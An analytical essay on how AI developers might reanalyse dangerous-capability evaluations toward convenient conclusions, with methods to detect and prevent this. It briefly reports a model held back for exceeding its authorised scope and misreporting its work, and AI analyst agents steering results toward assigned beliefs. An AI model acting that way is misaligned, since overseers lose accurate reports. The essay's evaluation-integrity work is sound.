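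In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, before training models that reached ASL-3. By version 2.1, it had also dropped that promise and adopted a general commitment to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. Its summary of version 2.1 mentions the new commitment but not the old one, and the page has no redline for that version, so readers would have had to compare the policies themselves to find the change.

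The original promise was meant to fix the next threshold before anyone knew how the next models would perform. Under the replacement, Anthropic reconsiders its thresholds just after finding that a model needs stronger safeguards, when it knows a good deal about what that model can do. The practical loss was limited, because version 2.1 had described several capabilities that would require more than ASL-3 before Opus 4 came out. A threshold written years in advance may also turn out to measure the wrong thing.

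The 2026 rewrite replaced a threshold that Anthropic was finding hard to rule out. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 fell short of the entry-level researcher threshold, a conclusion that relied heavily on a survey of its staff. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with one that is harder for a model to reach, compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic published its reasons for the change. Its April survey about Mythos Preview still included the old question, so readers could get some idea of how the model would have done under the old rule.

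Version 3.1 is the clearest example of a genuine clarification with large consequences. Readers had pointed out that "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In response, Anthropic publicly announced that it had chosen the first reading, which is the more natural one because the sentence is about progress.

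But the choice of reading may have determined the conclusion about Mythos Preview. Anthropic's technical staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which under the rejected reading would have put the company well over the threshold, unless the true gain was less than half as large. Anthropic wrote that the change didn't significantly alter the substance of the policy. That was presumably true of the policy as Anthropic had intended it, though not as some readers had understood it.

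Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". This is a reasonable aim, but the summary doesn't specify whether the new threshold is easier or harder for a model to reach. To find out whether the change mattered, a reader would have to apply both versions from the marked-up text to the next model's results.

### What the timing can show

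A policy change shortly before a release looks suspicious, but it should look less so if the company releases models often. If a company releases a model every four months and changes its policy on random days, about 7% of the changes will fall in the eight days before a release. If it releases one every month, about 26% will.

By this measure, the timing of version 2.2 was probably not a coincidence. Anthropic had changed its policy only three times since September 2023, counting the first version, and wasn't releasing major models every month. The timing of the 2026 revisions could more easily be a coincidence, because Anthropic published four versions in three months, and at that pace nearly every revision will be close to some release.

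However, a revision can be connected to a release for innocent reasons. Opus 4 was the first model to need the ASL-3 standard, so in the weeks before its release staff would have had to check every requirement closely for the first time. They could easily have noticed a badly worded footnote then, just as Heron's analyst noticed ambiguous questions when she had a reason to look. A company that wanted to avoid complying with the footnote would also have changed it in those weeks. The timing is about equally likely in both cases, so it is almost no evidence for either.

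The direction of the changes is more informative. If a company is simply fixing problems it notices before a release, some of the fixes should make the release harder. Anthropic's record is mixed. Version 2.1 added a threshold and version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight, while version 2.2 reduced what the company had to protect against and version 3.1 settled an ambiguity in favour of the more lenient reading. None of these changes shows what anyone's motives were. The most useful missing fact about version 2.2 is whether Anthropic's security met the old standard on 13 May 2025, which the company could disclose without discussing motives.

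### The release OpenAI called off

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had fallen short in testing. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users.

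OpenAI could easily have reinterpreted this threshold, because Jain gave no number and "didn't quite" suggests a near miss. It also had a respectable argument for release. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models. OpenAI could have decided that the model was acceptable on balance, and outsiders could not have pointed to a written rule that the decision broke.

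The cancellation is therefore evidence that a bad result can change what OpenAI does, which makes its favourable verdicts more informative than they would be if it always found a way to release. But it is only one case. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new product, and a run of incidents involving AI agents had made a risky release more damaging than usual.

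OpenAI also made this decision while it could still wait for a better model. By the time the Midas Project objected to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had already released the model, and accepting the stricter reading would have meant admitting a possible violation of state law.

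## Detecting conclusion-serving reanalysis

Outsiders can check a reanalysis by comparing dates, trying the analyses the company left out, and applying its new rules to other models. Some of these checks need only published documents, while others need the transcripts. None of them can establish a motive, and outsiders usually can't find out what the company would have done if the reanalysis had given the opposite result.

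### Comparing the analysis with the earliest plan

The cheapest check is to put every dated document in order and compare the final analysis with the earliest plan. For Heron, an outsider would:

1. collect the safety framework, both versions of the system card and any changelog, using web archives to find pages that the company has replaced;
2. write down what the earliest document specified, including the questions, the grader, the way of averaging and the 60% line;
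3. list every difference between that plan and the final analysis;
4. note whether the company declared each difference and gave a reason.

Heron's company would do poorly on the last step, because its revised card mentioned only a "quality review".

Medical researchers have done this on a larger scale, because clinical trials are supposed to register their planned outcomes in a public database before they start. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They looked for a protocol dated before each trial began. If they couldn't find one, they used the last registry entry from before the start date, consulting archived versions if the entry had since changed. One researcher then searched the published article for every planned outcome and any unplanned ones, a second checked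 the work, and a senior academic repeated it.

The team didn't comment on anyone's motives. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change, since there are often good reasons to make one. Even by this lenient standard, the articles correctly reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

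Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The team sent the journal a correction letter for each of these trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | How the journal handled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | All online, some also in print |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 | As online comments; one formal correction |
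| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | Rejected all |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | In print, after an average of 150 days |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | Rejected all |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took the team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* wrote that it wouldn't ordinarily consider letters that only pointed out discrepancies with a registry. Editors at *Annals* objected that plans can be poor and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They are right that plans can be poor, but the team accepted any change that researchers disclosed.

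These counts show how often researchers departed from their plans without saying so, not how often they did it to get a better result. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review in which eight earlier studies had examined whether switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results. It did in half the trials, and the reviewers thought that was probably an underestimate because they often couldn't see all the outcomes that had been measured.

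The method requires a dated plan. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol dated before the trial began, and AI developers rarely publish such plans. The best substitute may be the company's previous system card, which shows how the company scored the same test when it was evaluating a different model.

A timeline also misses anything that happened before the first dated document. If Heron's analyst had reopened the answer keys on 5 March, the original card would have given the score as 59% and there would have been no discrepancy to find.

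### Trying the paths the company didn't report

Someone with access to the transcripts can use a specification curve, which plots the findings from all reasonable analysis paths in order of size, to work out how unusual a reported finding is among all those the company could have reported. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, consider a path reasonable if it fits the theory, should be statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another path.

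Simonsohn and colleagues tried this on a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the public takes them less seriously. Four published critiques had each proposed a different analysis in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five choices, such as which storms to exclude and how to measure a name's femininity, and combined the reasonable options into 1,728 analyses. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and most were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant. Almost any change to the original analysis would have removed the effect, so readers didn't have to decide which critic was right.

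Suppose Heron's company wants to show that the model adds little to what novices could already use. It reports Heron's lead, which is how many percentage points Heron scores above some baseline. The company can choose from three exclusion rules, two graders and four baselines, which gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 paths. These are the invented leads:

| Questions | Grader | Lead over a rival's model | Lead over the company's previous model | Lead over a free open model | Lead over novices with a search engine |
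|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 200 | Original | 5 | 9 | 13 | 18 |
| Keep all 200 | Second | 4 | 8 | 12 | 17 |
| Drop 8 that timed out | Original | 8 | 12 | 16 | 21 |
| Drop 8 that timed out | Second | 7 | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| Drop 14 "ambiguous" | Original | 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Drop 14 "ambiguous" | Second | 3 | 7 | 11 | 16 |

The 24 leads range from 2 points to 21, with a median of 11. If the company reports that Heron is only 2 points ahead of a rival's model, that is the most favourable of the 24 results. If it drops the time-outs, uses the second grader and reports a lead of 11 points over its previous model, its result is in the middle.

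The 2-point lead is suspicious because an analyst who searched for the smallest lead would always get it, while one who picked a path at random would get it only once in 24 times. But an honest analyst would choose the path they think is best, and that path may happen to give the smallest lead.

In this example, the choice of baseline affects the lead most. The average lead is about 5 points over the rival's model and 18 over novices with a search engine. Changing the exclusion rule moves the average by at most 5 points, and changing the grader moves it by less than 1. If novices can already use the rival's model, that model may well be the right baseline. That leaves the six paths in its column, and an analyst who picked one at random would get the smallest lead 17% of the time.

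Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn against treating choices as arbitrary when one option is better. Five choices with two options each give 32 possible analyses. If one option is clearly better every time, only one analysis (3%) is fully justified, and its result could be anywhere on the curve. Del Giudice and Gangestad also warn against combining analyses that measure different effects. Heron's lead over a rival's model and its lead over a search engine are arguably different effects, so a separate curve for each baseline might be fairer.

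Whoever lists the paths can also influence how extreme a result looks. Heron's company could add a baseline of specialists who outscore the model, and 2 points would no longer be the smallest lead. A critic could make the 2-point lead stand out more by adding several weak baselines.

AI agents have made these lists much cheaper to produce. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had agents analyse survey data on whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, a question that 73 human teams had already studied. They told some agents that they favoured immigration, told others that they opposed it, and told the rest nothing about their views. The agents tried more than 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 remained after an AI review for major errors and other quality checks, and the whole set cost about $100.

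Miao and colleagues use such a list to calculate an "m-value" for a reported finding t:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of paths with a result ≤ t) and (share of paths with a result ≥ t)

A small m-value means that few reasonable analyses give such an extreme result. For Heron's 2-point lead, m is 2 × 1/24 = 0.083, the lowest value possible with 24 paths. A list this short therefore cannot give a value below 0.05.

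Of 897 analyses that human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the teams had chosen their analyses in the same way as the agents. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. They may be right, but about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, and a result can look extreme because the agents ran no similar analyses.

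They suggest using the same method for AI evaluations, where people choose among benchmarks and metrics. For Heron, the agents would need all the transcripts and a description of the test that didn't reveal which answer the company wanted.

### Applying the new rule to other models

If a company changes how it scores one model, an outsider can make the same change to the results of older models or rival systems, where nobody involved wants a particular answer. Suppose the rival's model originally scored 57% on Heron's 200 questions, and the company's previous model scored 53%. Heron got all 14 of the questions that its analyst dropped right, while the rival's model got eight and the previous model got seven. Dropping them lowers Heron's score by 3 points and leaves the other two almost unchanged.

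That is the pattern to expect if someone picked the questions from among Heron's right answers. A better check would be to have a biologist who hasn't seen any model's answers apply the written rule about ambiguity to all 200 questions, and then to rescore the three models. This would test the rule itself instead of one analyst's use of it.

A new rule can affect models differently for good reasons. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick the one correct answer. When the test's creators used slightly different questions and required models to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The easier format may have hidden a real difference between the models. If OpenAI had changed the format after seeing a tie, the unequal effect would have looked suspicious, even though the harder version was probably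 the better test.

This method requires other models' answers to the same questions, which outsiders can sometimes get by running public models. It doesn't detect a change that applies equally to every model but still helps the company, such as a stricter grader that lowers Heron's score below 60% without changing its rank.

### Counting the rechecks

An outsider can look for unequal scrutiny by counting how many welcome and unwelcome results the company rechecked, and how many of the resulting changes helped or hurt its conclusion. This requires a list of every recheck with the result before and after, which companies seldom publish.

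A sign test can help judge whether the changes are too one-sided to be luck. It starts by assuming that each change is equally likely to help or hurt the company, like a coin toss. The probability that all n changes help is then 1/2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three changes, 3.1% for five and 0.1% for ten. If eight of ten changes help, the test uses the probability of eight or more, which is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 5.5%.

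The test often misses real bias when there are only a few changes. Suppose a company's rechecks are so slanted that each change has an 80% chance of helping it. With five changes, the result would fall below the usual 5% cut-off only if all five helped the company, which would happen about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With twenty changes, at least 15 would have to help, which would happen about 80% of the time.

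The coin-toss assumption can also be wrong. If a bug marks right answers as wrong, every honest correction will raise the score. The sign test would also give a probability of 1 in 16,384 that all 14 of Heron's changes would lower the score, although dropping right answers could only lower it. It matters more that, as far as anyone knows, the analyst questioned none of the 76 wrong answers.

It's also important to know how many results change when nobody corrects anything. Between two of Yorke's identical runs of an AI judge, 105 verdicts changed, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other. About a third of the narrowest wins and defeats changed, compared with around 5% of the clearest ones.

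An analyst could exploit this variation without correcting any mistakes. If she reran the judge on 40 narrow defeats and left the narrow wins alone, about 13 of the defeats would probably become ties or wins. To tell whether a recheck did more than this, an outsider would have to rerun the original setup on the same answers and compare how many verdicts changed each time.

### Asking analysts who don't know the decision

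Independent analysts can redo the work without knowing what the company decided. Someone first removes the model's name, the release date, the original scores and the 60% line from Heron's files. Each analyst then gets the transcripts and a question, such as how often the model gives correct laboratory advice, and submits a dated analysis before seeing the company's. If nine of ten analysts put the score between 61% and 65%, the company would need a good explanation for its 59%.

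The analysts need the data because a finished report usually reveals little about how someone chose the analysis. In another part of their experiment, Miao and colleagues gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four scientific questions, then told them all to analyse the data rigorously. The agents tended to reach conclusions that matched their beliefs. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then read summaries of 40 of these analyses, without knowing that an AI had written them or what it had been told to believe. For 31 of the 40 analyses (78%), at least two of the three assigned reviewers found no major error. Those 31 included analyses from both sides of every question.

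The agents' logs show that two agents with opposite views on immigration began with almost the same result, a small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent that opposed immigration treated this as evidence for its view. The one that favoured immigration suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result, and decided to adjust for them. Each reaction is reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who saw only one final report would have little reason to object.

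Bertran and colleagues found that changing an AI analyst's beliefs had only a modest effect. Miao and colleagues required each agent to try 100 analyses and choose one to report, which probably gave its beliefs more influence. The gap between agents with opposing beliefs was near zero in the first ten analyses, grew over later ones, and grew again when the agents chose which analysis to report.

Outsiders can also test analysts, including the company's own, on data that contain no real effect. Miao and colleagues randomly reassigned the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any link with people's attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported opposing effects, though the gap was less than half as large. For Heron, an outsider could randomly decide, for each question, whether to swap Heron's answer with the previous model's. An analyst who kept finding that "Heron"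 was no better, however the answers were swapped, might be reaching that conclusion regardless of the data.

Human analysts are expensive, but one agent run in Miao and colleagues' study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Bertran and colleagues argue that people who use AI analysts should publish their exact prompts with their code, because encouraging an agent to search can change its conclusions.

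Blinding an analyst can be difficult because a model's transcripts may contain its name or show a recognisable style, and a well-known release is hard to disguise. Heron's transcripts would also have to go to people the company trusts with dangerous material, which rules out most outsiders. Any flaw in the original run would affect every analyst's results.

### Why the p-curve rarely helps

The p-curve is a test for p-hacking that plots the statistically significant p-values from many studies. If the studies are detecting a real effect, very small values such as 0.01 should be more common than values just under 0.05. If there is no effect and nobody has p-hacked, every value below 0.05 is equally likely. A cluster just under 0.05 suggests that researchers kept trying analyses until they reached significance.

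A p-curve is rarely useful for a single system card, which may contain few p-values or none. Reed and colleagues found that two of the three cards they compared didn't give confidence intervals for the virology test. A card's p-values usually come from the same model, and often from the same transcripts, so they aren't independent. The p-curve also leaves out non-significant results, such as "no significant help to novices", which are often the results a developer wants.

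A closer equivalent would be to collect scores from many system cards and count how many fall just below and just above a threshold. If ten out of twelve close scores were on the convenient side, a one-sided sign test would give a p-value of 1.9%. But the pattern might exist because companies had delayed models that scored just above the line. The test also needs a dozen close scores with published thresholds, and it could show a pattern across the cards but not which score someone had adjusted.

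### Tools for tracing an analysis

Most of these checks need a record of how someone got from transcripts to a finding. Such a record has become harder to keep because a single AI agent's work can fill hundreds of pages and evaluators use other AI models to read it. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, point out that evaluators then have to choose the judge model, the marking instructions and how much of the transcript to judge at a time. Each choice adds more ways to analyse the same transcripts.

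Transect is a free tool that UK AISI and the company Meridian Labs built to make such choices visible. An analyst writes down the categories of behaviour to look for, and one or more AI judges label each step of the transcript. The software stores the judges' instructions, what they read and their replies, and links each label to the relevant part of the transcript. An outsider who is given these files can examine the labels without running the judges again. The analyst can also rename a category, keep its definition the same, and test whether the labels change.

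In a demonstration, Pilditch and colleagues used it to study an AI agent's attempt at a machine learning research project, which had generated almost 13 million tokens. A judge labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times and gave 82% of them the same label every time. It labelled only two outputs as forming hypotheses. They note that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the judge may have missed some because each output could have only one main label. Consistent labels can still be wrong, so someone still has to compare a sample with human experts' judgments.

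The AI research organisation Transluce released a tool with a similar purpose in June. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that AI coding agents can speed up transcript analysis but may pick out unrepresentative examples, which a reader of the final answer wouldn't notice. With this tool, the agent writes its analysis as a short program in which some steps select transcripts from a database and others have an AI model read them. According to Transluce, a person can inspect the steps and require approval before the AI reading starts. Anyone with the program and data can run it again.

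In its own demonstration, Transluce looked for cheating on a set of programming tasks by selecting 200 successful runs and asking a model to flag suspicious ones. Any correction based on this check could only lower the success rate. The check is a sensible way to look for cheating that inflates a score, but it is one-sided, as a reader can see from the line of code that selects the runs.

An analyst's question can also presuppose its answer. Transluce's *Best Practices* warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if there isn't one. It recommends having the model rate each transcript separately and then comparing the ratings. For Heron, this would also let the analyst hide which model wrote each answer.

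Neither tool can show whether an analyst had already seen the results when she wrote her plan. Heron's analyst could read every transcript, decide which 14 questions to drop, and only then write a program that dropped them. The program would accurately record what she did on 20 April, but not why she chose those questions.

### What outsiders can't detect

No outside check can reliably reveal test runs that a company never disclosed. Suppose one company runs Heron's test once and gets 59%, while another runs it ten times and publishes the only score below 60%. Their system cards, timelines and published transcripts could look identical. An outsider could run the test again, but a higher score wouldn't show that the company had hidden anything, because the published score might have been a lucky first attempt. If the company had since changed or withdrawn the model, the outsider couldn't repeat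 the test on the original version.

Analyses that someone tried and dropped are just as hard to find, particularly if the company didn't need an extreme result. Suppose it would have accepted any lead below 12 points. In the invented table, 13 of the 24 paths give a lead that small, so an analyst who tried paths in random order would usually find one within two attempts. She could stop there and report 11 points, which is in the middle of the specification curve.

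People rarely record every analysis they consider and reject, so even the company may not know how many there were. If an AI agent did the work, its logs could contain all of them, but outsiders would only see those logs if the company had kept them and agreed to share them.

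## Preventing conclusion-serving reanalysis

Most safeguards against conclusion-serving reanalysis limit the analyst's choices, or hide which choice would help her employer, before she can steer the analysis toward the answer she wants. For example, a company can announce beforehand how many test runs there will be and what it will do about each possible score. Outsiders can't find a run that the company never disclosed, but such an announcement makes one much harder to hide.

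### Before the test: a plan with a decision rule

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, the analysis and the decision rule, with a date, before anyone sees the results. Vaccaro designed a template for experiments on AI models. Researchers who use it write down the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limits on time, tokens and retries, the main outcome, and the statistical test. If an AI judge will mark the answers, they specify its version, its instructions and how they will handle its refusals. They also decide whether a refusal by the tested model will count as a failure, lead to a retry or be excluded from the analysis.

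Vaccaro also asks for the pilot history, which covers how many prompts and models the researchers tried during development and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Otherwise, someone could try fifteen prompts, register the one that worked, and appear rigorous. Researchers must also attest that they haven't started collecting data. A dishonest team could lie about both, but the lie would then be on a dated public record.

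The plan can allow for surprises. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researchers commit to switching to harder questions from a backup set if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing a single main outcome that matches the deployment decision, and logging any departure from the plan, and the reason for it, when it happens.

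Vaccaro wrote the template for behavioural research, where a decision rule determines how to interpret a result. An AI developer also needs to state what it will do about the result, but companies rarely make this clear. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that developers usually don't explain why their results, which often seem strong, indicate safety.

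The complaint still applied in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model fell short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but wanted to know what kind of number would have shown that it met the threshold.

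Heron's company could have registered this rule in February:

| Score on the 200 questions | What the company will do |
|---|---|
| Below 55% | Treat the dangerous capability as ruled out |
| 55% to 65% | Add the extra safeguards and run 800 new questions; remove the safeguards only if Heron scores below 57% on those |
| Above 65% | Keep the extra safeguards and commission a laboratory study |

The company can work out in advance how often this rule would go wrong. A model whose true score is exactly 60% would score below 55% on the first test about 6.5% of the time. It would land in the middle band 87% of the time, and the larger test would then clear it about 4% of the time. In total, the rule would clear such a model about one time in ten. The second test raises the error rate, as extra analysis paths do, but here everyone knows the size of the increase in advance. Under this rule, Heron's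 score of 62% would have led straight to the 800 new questions.

A developer that doesn't want to publish a plan describing dangerous laboratory work can instead publish the plan's cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, so the developer can later show the plan to a reviewer and prove that the plan is unchanged. But a developer could publish hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the most convenient one, so it should register every hash in one public place, under its own name, and account for each.

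Some economists doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an AI experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it more necessary, because nothing else discourages people from trying many versions. Researchers who combine published studies already register their plans, although their data are available from the start and cost almost nothing to reanalyse. A company could also register its plan before reanalysing stored results. This would limit the number of new analyses, but the analyst would still know any scores she had already seen.

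### During the analysis: hiding the convenient answer

Some physicists disguise their data during analysis so that they can't tell which choices would give the result they expect. *Blind Analysis* (2015), by the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter, explains why physicists adopted this method. New estimates of physical constants had tended to fall suspiciously close to the published values, apparently because researchers looked for mistakes when a result seemed wrong and stopped when it seemed right. To disguise the data, a program might add a secret number to the results or swap the labels on the groups. The analysts fix bugs and choose exclusions using the disguised data, then remove the disguise and report the result, whatever it is.

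Suppose a program adds a secret number between −10 and 10 to Heron's score and shows the analyst 66%. The real score could be from 56% to 76%, so she can't tell whether it is above or below 60%. But she can still see that dropping the 14 questions lowers the score by about 3 points. Hiding the score would stop an analyst who only wants to get under 60%, but not one who picks whichever analysis gives the lowest score.

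Swapping labels works better against the second kind of analyst. If she receives the marks for Heron, its predecessor and a rival's model labelled A, B and C, she doesn't know which score to lower. She needs only the questions and answer keys to decide which questions are ambiguous, so the company can withhold every model's answers and marks. For human grading, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying details from the answers, shuffling them, and using graders who have no other part in the study.

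Blinding can delay the discovery of a real fault, since a strange result is often the first sign of one. A broken grader that marked every answer wrong would still attract attention, because the disguised score would be between −10% and 10%. A team that finds a subtler bug after removing the disguise can fix it and publish both scores.

When rechecking answers, the company should check all of them or a random sample of them all, never only those that led to an unwelcome result. Correcting mistakes in only one direction can leave the total about as wrong as before, as with the staff survey of Claude Opus 4.6. The people doing the recheck also shouldn't know the original marks.

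A random sample is only useful if it is large enough. Suppose the company rechecks a quarter of Heron's answers, 31 that the grader marked right and 19 that it marked wrong. It finds three mistakes in the first group and one in the second. Multiplying by four suggests that the grader wrongly accepted 12 answers and wrongly rejected four, for a corrected score of 116, or 58%. But the standard error of that correction alone is more than 3 percentage points. With 200 answers, the company should recheck them all. With 10,000 answers and the same error rates, a sample of 1,000 would reduce the standard error to about 0.8 points.

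### Afterwards: keeping both versions

A company that reanalyses its results should be able to reconstruct every earlier version of them. This means keeping the transcripts, settings, original marks and judge's instructions, along with a log of the analyses staff tried and dropped. Vaccaro encourages researchers to archive complete inputs and outputs because a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Sharing the final code is useful, but it lets other people repeat only the analysis the company chose to report.

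*Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting both the original and the revised analysis if researchers have to change a measure partway through a study. Anthropic did something similar when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores. It listed the old and new multi-agent scores together, 86.81% and 86.57%, and the changelog included enough detail for readers to see that the single-agent recheck had been one-sided. Heron's company could have written: "62% on all 200 questions; 59% without 14 that one analyst judged ambiguous after release."

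Not every difference between two analyses is cause for alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large study of the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numbers.

When a company changes a threshold, it should judge the next model under both the old wording and the new. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a section on the company's changed thresholds, which makes the changes easier to find. Giving a verdict under each version would also show whether the changes affected the verdict.

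People had asked whether AI progress would cross Anthropic's AI research threshold if it was steady or slowing overall, but dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. In its latest change to the threshold, in version 3.4 of its policy (July 2026), Anthropic decided that it would not, because there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but it also means that AI could double the speed of research without crossing the threshold if something else was slowing research down.

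By November, according to thezvi, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and possibly as much as threefold. The estimate was for a different internal model from Mythos 5.2, but thezvi considered the two reasonably close in capability. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold, and thezvi disagreed. If Anthropic had also given a verdict that compared the speed of research with what it would have been without AI tools, readers could have seen how much of the disagreement was about the model and how much about the definition.

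### A model plan for a staff survey

Staff surveys need a plan more than most tests, because a company can easily go back to the people whose answers it dislikes. After reviewing the Opus 4.6 survey, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, a way to give very low probabilities, and a description of how long each person had used the model. This invented plan follows that advice and adds rules for follow-up and for the decision:

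| Item | What the company commits to before sending the form |
|---|---|
| Title | "Survey of model capabilities", with no mention of a threshold or a hoped-for result |
| People | 60 technical staff, drawn at random from everyone who has used the model for at least 20 hours; the company will publish the number invited and their hours of use |
| Pilot | Five other people explain the question in their own words; the company then fixes the wording and discloses what it changed |
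| Question | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that within three months and with modest improvements in tools, this model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher here?" |
| Missing answers | Reported as missing and never counted as a yes or a no |
| Follow-up | Everyone gets the same written question from someone outside the release team and may revise their answer; the company keeps both answers |
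| Main result | The number of people whose original answer is 10% or more, with the revised count beside it |
| Fewer than 3 such answers | The survey supports ruling out the capability, but only together with a test of the model on real work |
| 3 to 11 | The survey is inconclusive, and the company can't use it to support ruling out |
| 12 or more, or fewer than 50 replies | The company doesn't rule out the capability and applies the safeguards |
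| Changes | Logged with a date and a reason; the company publishes the results both with and without the change |

The numbers 3 and 12 are arbitrary, and another company could defend different ones, but their consequences are known. If a tenth of the eligible staff put the chance at 10% or more, and all 60 people replied, the survey would get fewer than three such answers only about 5% of the time. A survey of 16 people would get no such answers 18% of the time.

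Because the main result counts the original answers, it will include some misunderstandings. The pilot should reduce them, and readers can compare the original count with the revised one. METR doubts that staff are good at predicting what a model will be able to do, and no plan can make them good at it, so under this plan a reassuring survey isn't enough on its own.

### Does preregistration work?

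The most striking evidence comes from registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone has the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in the article in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

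Preregistration probably doesn't account for that whole gap. Journals may reject ordinary papers with negative results, whereas a registered report gets published either way. Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they consider doubtful. But it's hard to believe that honest predictions succeed 96% of the time, so at least some of the gap must come from unsuccessful results being left unreported or turned into successful ones.

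Medicine had a similar drop in positive results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Among those published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had begun registering their main outcomes in advance, 2 of 25 (8%) did.

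Other things changed around 2000 too, and better routine care may have left new drugs less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed, which rules out one alternative explanation. The timing fits registration well, but a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials can't separate the effect of registration from other changes in cardiology.

Registering a plan without anyone reviewing it seems to achieve much less. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they didn't report fewer positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro mistakenly cites this paper as evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects.

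One likely reason is that researchers don't always follow their plans. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) checked 27 studies that a leading psychology journal had marked as preregistered. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the rest, one disclosed all of its departures and nine disclosed none. The undeclared outcome changes that Goldacre and colleagues found in medical trials were a similar failure.

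This suggests that an AI company's plan is most useful when someone outside the company reads it before the test and compares it with the result afterwards. The expected change in results is also reversed, because a developer testing for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find no effect. If preregistration works for AI evaluations, reassuring results should become less common, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

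### Who checks the company

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how much an outside reviewer can see at present. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research. METR could also draw on an earlier review. For that one, it had seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with staff, so it couldn't check the part of the survey most open to bias.

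Anthropic could also veto publication of the review. METR says this was because the review process was still a pilot, and reports that Anthropic didn't redact anything. Even an unused veto can distort the public record, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid one. But Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

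The companies that participated in METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but adds that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Reviewers should also keep old versions of their reviews. While METR (2025) was reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk, both organisations revised their documents several times. In 2026, METR published both versions of its Risk Report review and recommended reading the original, so readers can see which criticisms METR withdrew and why.

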